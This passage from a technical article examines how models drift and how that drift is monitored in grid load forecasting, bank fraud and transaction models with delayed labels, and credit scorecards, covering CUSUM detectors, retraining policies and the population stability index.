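ERCOT's tiny day-ahead error is also weak evidence that a model can extrapolate without human help, because staff had stopped using one forecasting model for the whole day and were choosing different models for different hours. The "actual" peak is itself an estimate, because meters can't record the demand of customers who have been cut off.

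Results for unattended models are mixed. *Interpretable Physics-Informed Load Forecasting for U.S. Grid Resilience* (2026) reports a neural network whose error on Texas load in 2024 and 2025 was 2.20% overall and 4.30% during extreme events. In California, temperatures above 30°C raised the average error by only about 3% in relative terms, according to *Reliable Grid Forecasting* (2026). One likely reason is that California gets such heat every summer, so the training data include many hot days.

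### Wrong weather forecasts and closed schools

When winter storm Elliott hit in December 2022, most grid operators in its path had forecast too little demand. Power Magazine, citing the official inquiry, reports that one operator underestimated the next day's load by 11.6%. PJM runs the grid for more than 65 million people in the eastern United States. Its day-ahead forecast for the morning peak of December 24 was 8.62% too low, according to Sotkiewicz's figures.

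During winter storm Fern in January 2026, forecasts were instead too high. PJM's *January Cold Weather Operations* (2026) describes a January 22 forecast of a record 147 GW for January 27. Load peaked at 140 GW on January 29. FactSet found that PJM, MISO and ERCOT overestimated demand in their peak hours by 5% to 12%, and notes that operators have a reason to err on the high side, since a shortfall can cause blackouts.

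PJM gives two causes for its forecast error. Temperatures on January 27 were 6°F higher than forecast, so the model received a wrong input. Schools and government offices also closed, which lowered demand at any given temperature, as the lockdowns had. PJM has to publish its day-ahead forecast by 1 p.m., but schools announce closures between 10 p.m. and 5 a.m. In Texas, ERCOT's *Winter Storm Fern* (2026) also cites milder weather and closures as causes.

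An operator can investigate an error in a demand forecast afterwards by rerunning the model with the measured temperatures. If the error disappears, the weather forecast caused it. If it remains, either the relation between weather and demand has changed or the model has extrapolated badly.

The two storms also show the risk of learning from a single extreme event. A model that had learned from Elliott to raise its forecasts in severe cold would have made larger errors in Fern. *Resilient Load Forecasting under Climate Change* (2026) similarly notes that informative data are scarce during an event and that rapid updates can be unstable.

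### How many days until an alarm

Grid operators know actual demand within about an hour, so they can monitor the forecast error itself. Suppose a model's average error over a day is normally 1.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.5 points (an invented figure), and the operator wants to detect a rise to 2.4%, a shift of two standard deviations. For a day with an error of e percent, a CUSUM detector adds 4e − 7.6 to its evidence of a shift. If daily errors are independent and roughly normal, a threshold of log 365, or 5.9, gives an average of at least a year between false alarms.

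| Day after the rise | Error | Evidence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.1% | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 2.7% | 3.2 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 2.3% | 1.6 | 5.6 |
| 4 | 2.6% | 2.8 | 8.4 (alarm) |

The KL divergence is 2 per day, so the first-order delay is 5.9/2, or about three days. A detector built for a rise to 1.9% would need about 12 days. At the French lockdown error of 4.83%, one day adds 11.7, so the alarm comes after the first day.

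Real daily errors are correlated, because a temperature forecast can stay wrong for days, as it did during Fern. The operator should therefore set the threshold by replaying several past winters and summers. Tracking the sign of the error also helps, because a power shortage is more dangerous than a surplus. Averages can hide the dangerous hours. Silverstein, an expert quoted by S&P Global, calls the average percentage error "wholly inappropriate" for judging forecasts, because the large misses are what matter.

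Correcting the forecast takes longer than detecting the change. *State-Space Models Win the IEEE DataPort Competition* (de Vilmarest and Goude, 2021) describes a 2021 competition in which entrants had to forecast each day's demand from data up to 8 a.m. the day before. If a lockdown began at noon on Tuesday, its effect would first appear in the data available on Wednesday morning, which are used to forecast Thursday. No monitor of past errors could correct the forecasts for Tuesday afternoon or Wednesday. After that, the error depends on how fast the model learns. In France, the filter with a jump still had about twice its normal error over the first month.

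### Data centers as a new kind of load

AI data centers add load that does not follow the weather or the working week. *Short-Term Load Forecasting for AI-Data Center* (Mughees, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes spikes in load when many users send requests and sudden drops when a training run is interrupted. *Deployment-Efficient Short-Term Load Forecasting in AI Data Centers via Sequence-to-Point Knowledge Distillation* (2026) reports that single computing nodes are harder to forecast than whole clusters, because one job starting or ending can change a node's load abruptly.

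*Regime-Adaptive Weighted Ensemble Learning for Computing-Driven Dynamic Load Forecasting* (2026) combines several models and changes their weights as a data center moves between operating regimes. The paper reports errors below 1% for minute-scale forecasts and argues that fixed weights may respond too slowly to rapid ramps in load.

These studies forecast the load of individual data centers, so they don't show how much data centers have worsened forecasts for a whole grid. A new data center probably affects grid forecasts in two ways. It raises demand on a date the grid operator knows in advance, so staff can adjust the forecast by hand. After that, its demand varies with computing jobs that the operator can't see unless the owner shares the schedule.

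*AdaptLSTM* (2026) tested forecasts of the computing workloads behind such loads, using activity in Alibaba's cloud. After a sudden change in one data set, the average error of a fixed network rose about fourfold, from 0.033 to 0.129. On another data set, updating the network only when its errors suggested drift, at 20% of time steps, achieved more than half the improvement of updating at every step.

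### Continuous adaptation or alarms

A model that updates every day needs no alarm threshold, and it can adapt to changes too small or too slow to trigger an alarm. In France, updating did not reduce accuracy before the lockdown, when the Kalman filter's error was slightly below the fixed GAM's.

In the competition, De Vilmarest and Goude forecast the load of an undisclosed region, about 1,100 MW on average, in January and February 2021. Their neural network had an average error of 16.7 MW without adaptation. The error was 35.4 MW with a filter that made one abrupt correction in March 2020 and then assumed no further change, and 12.4 MW with one that kept learning quickly throughout. A single correction after an alarm can therefore be worse than no response if conditions keep changing. But the fast setting was not the best one on earlier data, so an operator can't simply choose the highest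 learning rate and keep it.

Human judgment did not help much either. The team kept changing its method during the competition, often because a forecast had done well for a few days. It won with an error of 10.84 MW, but keeping its first strategy would have lowered the error to 10.51 MW.

The main danger of adaptation is that the model also learns from bad data. If a metering fault makes one day's load look 10% too low, a filter with a gain of 0.91 lowers the next forecast by 9.1 points, as it would after a real drop during a lockdown. Even without a filter, an unusual day can distort later forecasts if the model uses past loads as inputs. February 5 had been unusual in each of the previous three years, perhaps because of a local holiday, so de Vilmarest and Goude lowered their forecast for that day in 2021. They also had to edit the recorded load for February 5, because their models used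 it to forecast February 12.

Blackouts cause the same problem on a larger scale, because metered load excludes the demand that was disconnected. At the worst point in February 2021, ERCOT had disconnected 20,000 MW, about a quarter of the estimated peak. A model that updated on the metered load would have learned to predict lower demand in extreme cold. For Winter Storm Fern, ERCOT (2026) added known demand reductions back to the metered load and got a peak of 84,558 MW. Operators need to make such corrections before an adaptive model updates on the data.

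One safeguard is to withhold any reading that produces a very large forecast error from the filter until someone has checked it, for example against metered generation, which must match consumption almost exactly. In a real lockdown, this might delay adaptation by a day. With a gain of 0.09, the filter would not need this check for a one-day fault, but it would take weeks to adapt to a real change.

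Adaptation can also hide a change from grid operators. By May 2020, the best French filter's errors were close to normal, so a monitor that tracked only those errors would have had little to detect, even though the fixed GAM was still wrong by about 3%. Operators can avoid this by running a frozen copy of the model alongside the adaptive one and applying the CUSUM detector to the frozen copy's errors. An alarm can then prompt staff to look for a cause and trigger an increase in the filter's gain.

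## Bank transaction models whose labels arrive late

A bank has to wait for the true outcome of a transaction and then for its staff to approve a retrained model, and a faster alarm shortens neither wait. A grid operator, by contrast, knows within about an hour whether a demand forecast was right.

### A transaction model at a Luxembourg bank

Simonetto and colleagues at the University of Luxembourg measured the effect of these waits at BGL BNP Paribas. The bank's model accepts or refuses a transaction based on the client's recent ones. The data cover 1,093,587 labelled transactions over 5.6 years, about 535 a day. The real model was too sensitive to share, so the team built a similar one, a random forest of 100 decision trees, and trained it on the first 400,000 transactions.

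The researchers scored the model with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which suits data where one outcome is rare and is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for guessing. At this bank, a difference of 0.01 corresponds to about 3,000 transactions. Without retraining, the model scored 0.5595 on the first 20,000 test transactions and 0.5443 on the last batch. In between, its score ranged from 0.5169 to 0.6099, so the decline was not steady.

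The bank's labels arrive 10 days after each transaction, and a new model is deployed 28 days after training. A model trained on March 1 can therefore learn from transactions up to February 19 and starts scoring transactions on March 29.

The team compared three policies: never retraining, retraining after a fixed number of transactions, and retraining when a detector raises an alarm. They tried 15 detectors, which track the inputs, the model's uncertainty or its errors. The bank's security rules forbid updating a model on live data without manual checks, so the model can't adapt every day, unlike the French load forecasts.

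### What the delays cost

| Policy | MCC without delays | MCC with delays |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduled retraining, average over seven intervals | 0.5875 | 0.5857 |
| Best policy of any kind | 0.5909 | 0.5871 |

The best policy in both columns used a detector that tracks errors, though a different one in each. The delays lowered the average score for scheduled retraining by 0.0018 (roughly 540 transactions) and the best detector-triggered score by 0.0038 (roughly 1,140). An average and a maximum aren't directly comparable, so these figures don't prove that delays hurt detectors more.

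Simonetto and colleagues conclude that ignoring the delays overstates the benefit of detectors by up to 39.86%. This figure would fit the gain in MCC over never retraining if the unretrained model scored about 0.578 overall, because the gain would then be 0.0133 without delays and 0.0095 with them. It can't be a percentage of the MCC itself, because the two best scores differ by less than 1%.

The team also varied the deployment delay alone. For the same number of retrainings, accuracy improved when the delay was halved and worsened when it was doubled. On a public data set about electricity prices, no retraining policy beat the original model with the bank's delays of 10 and 28 days. With delays of one and nine days, error-based detectors gave the best results for 12 or more retrainings.

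### Training data, tuning and the number of retrainings

Two choices made before any alarm was raised affected performance more than the delays did. One was the window, the number of recent transactions to train on. With delays, scheduled retraining scored 0.5723 with a window of 50,000 transactions, 0.5857 with 400,000 and 0.5841 with all available data. The gap between the shortest window and the best one is about seven times the average drop in score caused by the delays.

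The other choice was the model's settings, such as the depth of its trees. In a test without delays, tuning them once raised the MCC from 0.5678 to 0.5887. Repeating the tuning at every retraining did not raise it further. Retraining the tuned model every 20,000 transactions instead of every 400,000 added only 0.0045 to the MCC.

Detectors need tuning too, and their best settings depend on the label delay. Ten settings of HDDM-A, an error-based detector, were among the best trade-offs at the original deployment delay. All ten remained so when the delay doubled, but none did when it halved. A bank that speeds up its approvals should therefore retune its detectors. Scheduled retraining was less sensitive to the delay. All four of its best settings remained among the best trade-offs when the delay halved, and three did when it doubled.

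Deploying a model costs this bank far more than training it, so the team measured cost by the number of retrainings and compared policies on that number and accuracy. Schedules were best for up to seven retrainings, and neither schedules nor error-based detectors had a clear advantage between seven and 22. Above 22, the detectors matched the schedules' accuracy with fewer retrainings. One detector, HDDM-W, was more accurate with 32 retrainings than the most accurate schedule was with 136.

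If transactions arrived at an even rate, the test period lasted about three and a half years. Seven retrainings in that time would mean one every six months, and 22 would mean one every two months. With 136, a new model would enter the 28-day approval process every nine or ten days, so staff would always be checking about three at once.

### Two streams of fraud labels

Card fraud teams get some labels quickly and the rest much later. *Credit Card Fraud Detection* (Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues, 2017) describes a real system in which a model scores every authorized transaction. Investigators phone the cardholders about the most suspicious transactions and record whether each one was fraudulent. In the paper's experiments, investigators could check 100 cards a day.

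Every other transaction stays unlabelled until the customer disputes it or enough time passes for the bank to assume it was genuine. The card issuer can reverse a disputed payment, which is called a chargeback. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) puts the wait for fraud labels at 30 to 180 days. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* gives 120 to 180 days for a complete set of labels in payment systems, although many frauds are discovered sooner.

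The quick labels are a biased sample because they cover only the transactions that the model scores as most suspicious. Suppose a bank handles 100,000 transactions a day, of which 200 are fraudulent. Investigators check the 100 with the highest scores and find 50 frauds. The fraud rate is 50% among the checked transactions and 0.2% overall. Now a new scheme adds 100 frauds a day, all of which the model gives low scores. Investigators still find 50 frauds in 100 alerts, so the model seems to work as well as before, but the share of frauds it catches has dropped from 25% to 17%. The bank learns this only when the chargebacks arrive.

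Dal Pozzolo and colleagues found that importance weighting, which can correct some biased samples, made the alerts less precise. The method gives each checked transaction a weight inversely proportional to its chance of being checked. The transactions most likely to be fraud are also the most likely to be checked, so they get the smallest weights, although they are the most important ones for the model to learn from. Weighting also can't represent frauds that the model scores so low that nobody ever checks them. It worked when the team picked labelled transactions at random from those above €500, because selection then depended only on the transaction amount, which is an input to the model.

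The team had more success when they trained one classifier on investigators' labels and another on the delayed labels, then averaged the two fraud probabilities. They tested this on ten data streams, each of which joined two non-consecutive months. After the abrupt change where the months joined, the share of alerted cards that were fraudulent fell in relative terms by 7.7% for the combined model and by 12.5% for a model that used only delayed labels.

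Blocked transactions also leave a gap in the labels, because a payment that never happens can't lead to a chargeback. In *Counterfactual evaluation of machine learning models*, a talk about the payment company Stripe, Manapat proposed adding randomness to the model's decisions. For example, a company could let through one in 20 of the payments it would normally block and count each of them 20 times. This gives an unbiased estimate of how many blocked payments were genuine, but it lets some fraud through.

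*Class Weighting versus Amount Conditioning in Credit-Card Fraud Detection* (2026) points out another problem with monitoring only alerts: the set of alerts changes whenever the bank changes its model, even if fraud stays the same. Averages over all traffic aren't a good substitute. In that study, the importance of each input to a fixed model's scores changed more than four times as much for frauds as for transactions in general.

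### How much fraud models deteriorate

In *Proactive Detection of Model Degradation in Financial Fraud Prediction with Delayed Labels* (2025), Sethi, Gupta and colleagues at Mastercard trained a model on two months of card transactions and tested it on six later months. The share of fraud it caught, by value, fell by 55.6% from the first test month to the last, and the number of genuine transactions it flagged tripled. On a second data set, where the task was to classify whole accounts, the share caught fell by 32.4%.

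Like Amoukou and colleagues, they also trained a second model to predict the first one's errors. It raised an alarm in month 4 on both data sets, while the fastest of four standard monitors did so in month 5 and a test of the individual inputs did so in month 6. The comparison covers only two episodes and doesn't match false-alarm rates. The second model also misjudged how much the share of fraud caught had fallen. It estimated a 34.1% fall when the true fall was 55.6%, and a 51.3% fall when the true fall was 32.4%.

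Retraining doesn't always restore accuracy. In *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* (2026), a fraud detector's F1 score fell from 0.27 to 0.20 over four successive periods, and the best retrained version scored 0.22 in the last period. Part of the decline may come from a drop in the fraud rate, which tends to lower precision even if the detector is as good as before.

Inputs can also change without harming a model's performance. Dasari (2026) found in *When to Retrain* that 190 of 428 inputs shifted between the first and second halves of a public fraud data set, but the model did not consistently lose accuracy.

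### Fraudsters react to the model

A model that blocks one kind of fraud gives criminals a reason to try another. The resulting concept shift can barely change the distribution of inputs. Suppose small online purchases make up 20% of the bank's 100,000 daily transactions, and 10 of those 20,000 purchases are fraudulent. If 100 of the bank's 200 daily frauds then move there from other kinds of transaction, the share of small online purchases rises only from 20.0% to 20.1%, but their fraud rate rises elevenfold, from 0.05% to 0.55%.

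By the CUSUM formula, with a limit of one false alarm a year, detecting the change in the purchase share would take about 5.6 million transactions, or 56 days. Detecting the change in the fraud rate would take about 1,900 labelled purchases, little more than two hours' worth, but the bank may wait months for those labels.

*Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce* (2021) notes that fraudsters also occasionally retry old methods to see whether the system still catches them. A model retrained only on recent data may no longer detect those methods. Genuine covariate shift happens too, for example when people shop differently during holidays, so a bank can't assume that every change is an attack.

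### Adding up the exposure

A bank's exposure to a harmful change is the extra money it loses before a repaired model takes over:

exposure = extra loss per day × (labelling delay + detection delay + deployment delay)

A bank that detects the change from inputs alone still has to wait for labels before it can retrain, so the labelling delay counts once toward the time until retraining, whichever signal raises the alarm.

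The table assumes an extra loss of €10,000 a day. The first row uses the Luxembourg delays with an invented detection delay of five days. The second assumes that the bank waits 120 days for complete chargeback data. The third assumes that investigators supply labels within a day, that the change is hard to detect, and that approval takes two days.

| Case | Labelling | Detection | Deployment | Exposure | With instant detection |
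|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luxembourg delays | 10 days | 5 days | 28 days | €430,000 | €380,000 |
| Complete chargebacks | 120 days | 5 days | 28 days | €1,530,000 | €1,480,000 |
| Quick checks and approval | 1 day | 30 days | 2 days | €330,000 | €30,000 |

Deployment delay causes the largest share of the loss in the first case, labelling delay in the second and detection delay in the third. Instant detection would save 12% of the loss in the first case, 3% in the second and 91% in the third. In the first case, halving the approval time would save €140,000, almost three times as much as instant detection.

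If the daily loss grows over time, each day cut from the delay saves more money, because the last days before the repair are the most expensive. With the Luxembourg delays and a daily loss that starts at zero and rises by €500 a day, instant detection would reduce the exposure by about 22% instead of 12%.

Sometimes a faster detector saves nothing. The best training window in Luxembourg held about two years of transactions, so ten days after a change, only 1.3% of it would be new. If the bank needs at least 30 days of new data, the time to repair is

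max(detection delay, 30 days) + labelling delay + deployment delay

This is 68 days whether the alarm comes on day 1 or day 30. An earlier alarm also makes no difference if the bank releases models only on fixed dates and both alarms lead to the same release. A three-week fraud campaign would end before any retrained model could arrive under the Luxembourg delays.

A fast alarm helps much more if staff can act without a new model. Investigators can write a rule that blocks a specific pattern, such as online payments to an unsecured website. Suppose such a rule takes one day to write and stops 60% of the extra loss. With the Luxembourg delays, an alarm on day 15 followed by the rule reduces the exposure from €430,000 to €268,000. If an input monitor raises the alarm on day 5 instead, the exposure falls to €208,000, even though the new model still arrives on day 43.

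The bank can also shorten the wait for labels. *Mind the Gap* (Sarig, Guy and colleagues, 2025) used signals that appear soon after a transaction as provisional labels for models that predict non-payment at Meta. These labels are noisier than true ones, but using them in live operation increased revenue after subtracting unpaid bills.

### Retraining on a schedule or on an alarm

The strongest evidence for retraining on a schedule comes from Dasari, who ran 3,933 simulations with a fixed budget of retrainings and a delay before each new model took effect. The table shows accuracy after the change on synthetic data, for models that stay fixed between retrainings. The budget was 5, 10 or 20 retrainings over 10,000 observations. ADWIN, described earlier, is the detector that compares recent errors with older ones.

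| Policy | Abrupt change | Gradual change | Recurring change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed schedule | 70.3% | 71.2% | 56.0% |
| Alarm at an error threshold | 61.8% | 61.4% | 60.1% |
| Alarm from ADWIN | 61.4% | 55.2% | 57.8% |
| Never retrain | 48.9% | 50.1% | 52.5% |

The alarms did worse mainly because they used their retraining budgets badly. The error threshold used 66% to 77% of its retrainings before the change, in response to noise. ADWIN often failed to detect gradual changes and left most of its budget unused. With slower deployment, the error threshold's accuracy after an abrupt change rose from 49.3% to 71.7%, because it couldn't start another retraining while one was under way. These results are evidence against poorly calibrated alarms more than against alarms in general.

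Dasari assumed that labels arrive immediately. Late labels would delay an error-based alarm, while scheduled retraining would continue on older data, so the advantage of scheduled retraining might grow. Retraining triggered by alarms did better when changes recurred, as can happen when fraudsters retry old methods, but the difference was not statistically significant.

The Luxembourg result of 32 retrainings against 136 is part of the case for alarms. *When to retrain a machine learning model* (Regol, Schwinn and colleagues, 2025) adds a comparison on seven data sets, using a total cost that combines prediction errors with the cost of retraining. Averaged over a range of retraining costs, one version of ADWIN had a lower total cost than a tuned schedule on six of the seven.

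A method from Regol and colleagues had a lower cost than both ADWIN and the schedule on all seven data sets. It forecasts the accuracy of the current model and of possible replacements, and retrains only when the expected benefit outweighs the cost of retraining. Detectors such as ADWIN respond to change without accounting for that cost. On one data set, ADWIN retrained once whether the retraining cost was low or high, while the ideal policy retrained 5.6 times on average when it was low and never when it was high. However, the forecasting method needs recent accuracy figures, which a fraud team may not have for months.

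*Multi-objective drift-aware MLOps agent for model retraining* (Valli V and Ji, 2026) describes a policy trained to decide when to update a model that predicts flight delays. The model's F1 score was 0.21 with this policy, compared with 0.17 with scheduled updates and 0.15 with updates triggered by an alarm threshold, and the policy made far fewer updates. However, about 17.5% of the flights were late, so predicting a delay for every flight would score about 0.30. Because the model did worse than that, the result is weak evidence about when a bank should retrain.

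The evidence for retraining on a schedule conflicts less than it seems to with the evidence for retraining when a detector raises an alarm. Dasari favored schedules but allowed at most 20 retrainings. In Luxembourg, schedules were also best with up to seven retrainings, there was no clear winner up to 22, and detectors did better only above that. A bank that approves two models a year therefore has little reason to let a detector choose the dates, although it still needs alarms to know when to write emergency rules. For banks that can retrain more often, Dasari suggests a regular schedule with extra retrainings after alarms, but did not test this.

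## Credit scoring and the population stability index

A scorecard is a model that turns an applicant's details, such as income and past repayments, into a credit score. Lenders typically count a loan as a default once payments are 90 days late, and they look for defaults over a year or more. No borrower can be that late in the first three months, and many fall behind much later. In *Credit card delinquencies are higher than in 2019*, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) followed US credit cards by the year people opened them. Just under 6% of the cards opened in 2016 were seriously late after two years, and about 8% after four.

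Because of this wait, lenders also compare current applicants with those in the data used to build the scorecard. They usually measure the difference with the population stability index (PSI), which they can calculate as soon as applications arrive.

### Calculating the index

The lender sorts the reference scores into bins and counts how many current applicants fall into each. If q is a bin's share of the reference data and p its share of current applicants, then, with natural logarithms,

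PSI = Σ (p − q) · log(p/q)

This is the KL divergence of p from q plus that of q from p. Potgieter, Van Zyl and colleagues (2023), in *The Population Resemblance Statistic*, give an example with 50 borrowers and five bins:

| Bin | Reference share | Current borrowers | Current share | Contribution to PSI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 3 | 6% | 0.1686 |
| 2 | 20% | 8 | 16% | 0.0089 |
| 3 | 20% | 12 | 24% | 0.0073 |
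| 4 | 20% | 13 | 26% | 0.0157 |
| 5 | 20% | 14 | 28% | 0.0269 |
| Total | 100% | 50 | 100% | 0.2274 |

By custom, lenders take no action when the PSI is below 0.10, investigate when it is between 0.10 and 0.25, and may rebuild the scorecard when it is higher. Potgieter and colleagues trace the name and the thresholds to Edward Lewis's 1994 book *An Introduction to Credit Scoring*. Lewis did not derive the thresholds from a sample size or an error rate, and Yurdakul (2018), in *Statistical Properties of Population Stability Index*, notes that lenders still use them without reference to false alarms or missed changes.

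When the mean of a normally distributed score shifts by δ standard deviations, the PSI is about δ². A PSI of 0.10 therefore corresponds to a shift of 0.32 standard deviations, and a PSI of 0.25 to a shift of 0.5. The CUSUM detector described earlier was designed to detect a shift of 0.5 standard deviations.

PSI is slower than CUSUM because lenders usually calculate it for a whole batch. Suppose a lender receives 1,000 applications a month, calculates PSI at the end of each month and investigates if it exceeds 0.10. If the mean score moves by half a standard deviation in the middle of a month, that month's PSI is only about 0.06, because half the applications came before the change. The alarm comes at the end of the next month, about 45 days after the change. The CUSUM detector needs about 74 applications, which arrive in a little over two days. The extra six weeks matter even to a lender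 that waits a year for outcomes, because bad loans made in those weeks stay on its books.

PSI also doesn't measure the direction of a change. Suppose bin 1 holds the riskiest borrowers and the default rates in the five bins are 20%, 10%, 6%, 3% and 1%. The expected default rate is then 8% for the reference population and 5.3% for the current borrowers in the table. If the counts were in the opposite order, with 14 borrowers in the riskiest bin and three in the safest, PSI would still be 0.2274, but the expected default rate would be 10.2%. Neither change in the default rate shows whether the scorecard's predictions are wrong, because a good scorecard would predict both.

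### How much of the index is sampling noise

In a small sample, a single borrower's bin can determine whether the lender rebuilds its scorecard. If one of the three borrowers in bin 1 had been in bin 2 instead, PSI would have risen from 0.23 to 0.31 and passed the upper threshold. If a bin is empty, PSI is infinite, as *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (2023) points out.

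With n current cases, m reference cases and B bins, PSI for an unchanged population is approximately

(1/n + 1/m) · χ²

where χ² is a chi-square variable with B − 1 degrees of freedom. A chi-square variable's average equals its degrees of freedom, so with ten bins and a very large reference set, PSI averages 9/n. For 50 cases, that average is 0.18. The chance of exceeding a threshold of 0.2 is the chance that the chi-square variable exceeds 0.2 × 50 = 10, which is 35%. For 100 cases, the variable has to exceed 20, which happens 1.8% of the time. If the reference set also has only 100 cases, the noise doubles and the false-alarm rate goes back to 35%.

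Most lenders also monitor the scorecard's inputs separately. If each of 14 independent features has a false-alarm rate of 1.8%, the chance that at least one raises an alarm is 1 − 0.982¹⁴, or about 22%. At a rate of 35% per feature, at least one alarm is almost certain. Related features tend to raise false alarms together, so fewer days have at least one alarm than if the features were independent.

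*When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf* (Singh, 2026) simulated 30 days of monitoring on a US census data set with 14 features. Singh drew each day's cases from the reference data, so every alarm was false, and computed PSI with ten bins and a threshold of 0.2. The table compares the results, averaged over five repetitions, with values from the chi-square formula.

| Cases a day | One feature raises an alarm | At least one of 14 does | Expected alarm days in 30 | Alarm days in Singh's simulation |
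|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 35% | 99.8% | 29.9 | 30.0 |
| 100 | 1.8% | 22% | 6.7 | 29.0 |
| 150 | 0.04% | 0.6% | 0.2 | 12.2 |
| 200 | 0.0008% | 0.01% | 0.003 | 1.6 |

The formula greatly underestimates the false-alarm rate for 100 cases or more. Part of the gap comes from the chi-square approximation. When Potgieter and colleagues simulated 100 cases in ten equal bins, PSI reached 0.25 in 0.86% of samples, almost three times the 0.30% that the formula gives. This difference is too small to explain 29 alarm days. Rare values may explain more of the gap, because census data contain many of them, which makes the bins unequal. A bin that should hold 2% of cases is empty in about 13% of samples of 100. If the software replaces the zero with 0.0001 to avoid an infinite result, that bin alone adds 0.11 to PSI. A lender should therefore measure the false-alarm rate by drawing samples from its own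 reference data.

Singh's results for other detectors are less reliable. Singh describes a large reduction in false alarms from the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. But in the detailed results, the KS rows with and without the correction are identical at every sample size, and so are the MMD rows. Singh also gives the corrected level as about 0.007, although 0.05/14 is 0.0036. Without a correction, KS tests on 14 independent features at the 5% level should raise an alarm on about 15 days in 30, yet Singh reports at most 0.4. Repeated values in the data make KS tests less likely to raise an alarm, but a correction may also have been applied in both versions.

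Singh also increased the age of the simulated people gradually over ten days, with apparently 200 cases a day. For an increase of five years, PSI raised its first alarm after 5.2 days on average and KS after 7.4. For an increase of 20 years, KS was slightly faster, at 2.0 days against 2.6 for PSI. PSI had eight times as many false-alarm days as KS, so these delays aren't directly comparable.

The lockdowns of 2020 caused a similar problem for the lender Home Credit. In *The Hidden Statistics Behind Credit Risk*, Burakov and Sudjianto (2026) calculated weekly PSI for the number of credit inquiries per applicant in the lender's data. PSI spiked in April 2020, when applications collapsed and one week's sample contained only 82 applications. With ten bins, a sample that small has an average PSI of about 0.11 even if the distribution hasn't changed. From May onward, PSI was below the April spike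 but stayed elevated for weeks, and Burakov and Sudjianto conclude that only this later rise was real.

Burakov and Sudjianto recommend drawing a 95% confidence band around PSI and acting only if the whole band is above zero. This helps with large samples but flags drift too easily in small ones, because PSI can't be negative and, in small samples, averages well above zero even when the population hasn't changed. One of Potgieter and colleagues' samples has 7, 8, 8, 10 and 17 borrowers in five equal bins, for a PSI of 0.114. Burakov and Sudjianto's formula gives a band from about 0.02 to 0.20, so the sample would count as real drift. By the chi-square formula, however, 22% of samples of this size from an unchanged population would have a PSI of at least 0.114.

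### The case for a fixed threshold

With very large samples, significance tests detect changes too small to matter. Potgieter and colleagues examined six samples of 10,000 borrowers from a South African financial company, each sorted into 20 bins with an expected count of 500 per bin. The KS test rejected the hypothesis of no change at the 1% level for all six. In one of them, every bin held between 445 and 550 borrowers and PSI was 0.0025. Few lenders would want to rebuild a scorecard over such a difference. PSI measures the size of the change, so with a fixed threshold, collecting more data doesn't make a trivial change look important.

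However, PSI can be low by the usual thresholds even when individual bins change greatly. In another of the six samples, two bins held only 150 and 170 borrowers instead of 500, and PSI was 0.106, barely high enough to call for an investigation.

Potgieter and colleagues also criticize PSI for rarely reaching 0.25 when the true value is 0.10. With 500 borrowers and ten bins, it did so in only 0.03% of simulations. This is arguably correct behaviour, because 0.10 is well below the threshold for rebuilding the model. The results for 50 borrowers are stronger evidence against PSI, because it reached 0.25 in 24% of samples when the population had not changed.

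Potgieter and colleagues' own test allows each bin's share to move by a tolerance δ before it counts as a change. If default rates within the bins stay the same, the average default rate can't change by more than δ times the sum of those rates. In the five-bin example, the rates add up to 40%, so a tolerance of two percentage points limits the change to 0.8 points. But Potgieter and colleagues recommend a δ that shrinks as the sample grows. At 10,000 borrowers it is only 0.15 points, and a sample with a PSI of 0.0045 was enough for the test to indicate rebuilding. With large samples, the test can therefore flag very small shifts, a problem that a fixed threshold avoids.

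A lender can combine both ideas by acting only when PSI exceeds the customary threshold and is also too large to be noise. With ten equal bins and a large reference set, PSI exceeds 21.7/n in about 1% of unchanged samples. That noise limit is 0.43 for 50 cases, 0.11 for 200 and 0.002 for 10,000. PSI has to exceed the higher of the two limits, which is the noise limit with fewer than about 200 cases and the customary threshold with thousands. A lender that monitors many features would need a stricter noise limit.

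### Scorecards in the pandemic

In spring 2020, US unemployment rose to 14.8%, but recorded late payments fell. *Why is the Default Rate So Low?* (Dettling and Lambie-Hanson, 2021) attributes this to government income support and to forbearance, which lets borrowers postpone payments. Under the CARES Act of March 2020, people with federally backed mortgages could postpone payments for up to a year. If they were up to date when the relief began, lenders could not report them as late. Insurance Journal's *Fed Warns Credit Scores ‘May Lose Some Power’ After Covid* (2021) reports that about 8% of borrowers were already behind on their mortgages when they entered forbearance, and that lenders then reported the vast majority of them as current.

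The label "default" had therefore changed meaning. *Learned Monotone Recurrent Features in Governed Credit Scoring* (2026) reports that 0.68% of US mortgages made in 2020 and 1.00% of those made in 2021 ever became 90 days late, compared with 0.83% to 0.89% of the loans used to develop its models. A scorecard retrained on such labels could give job loss almost no weight in predicting repayment. Dettling and Lambie-Hanson found that the share of borrowers who were late or in forbearance did follow unemployment closely, so lenders could have seen the distress by counting both groups.

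Forbearance and government support also changed the inputs. Credit scores rose partly because people fell behind less often, but *Credit Scores Since the COVID-19 Outbreak* (Kowalik, Liu and Wang, 2021) argues that the main reason was that they used less of their card limits. Federal student loan payments were on hold, so borrowers could not miss them. *Freezing student loan payments helped boost credit scores* (Fortune, 2022) reports that the average score of low-income student borrowers was 48 points higher in late 2021 than in 2016.

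The higher scores later proved misleading. Late payments on cards and car loans began to rise again in the third quarter of 2021 and were back at or above their earlier levels by early 2023 (Adams, Barnes and colleagues, 2025, *A Note on Recent Dynamics of Consumer Delinquency Rates*). *The Role of Credit Scores* (Sánchez and Mori, 2023) found that people whose scores had recently passed 600 were late on their cards more often than the general population.

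In *The Effects of Credit Score Migration*, Driscoll, Flagg and colleagues (2024) measured how much this movement between score groups mattered for car loans. They grouped loan balances from late 2023 first by the borrowers' recent scores and then by their scores from the end of 2019.

| Score group | Share of balances, recent scores | At least 30 days late | Share of balances, 2019 scores | At least 30 days late |
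|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 620 | 16.9% | 15.2% | 24.0% | 10.4% |
| 620 to 719 | 28.5% | 2.6% | 31.6% | 2.5% |
| Above 719 | 54.6% | 0.3% | 44.4% | 0.4% |
| All | 100% | 3.5% | 100% | 3.5% |

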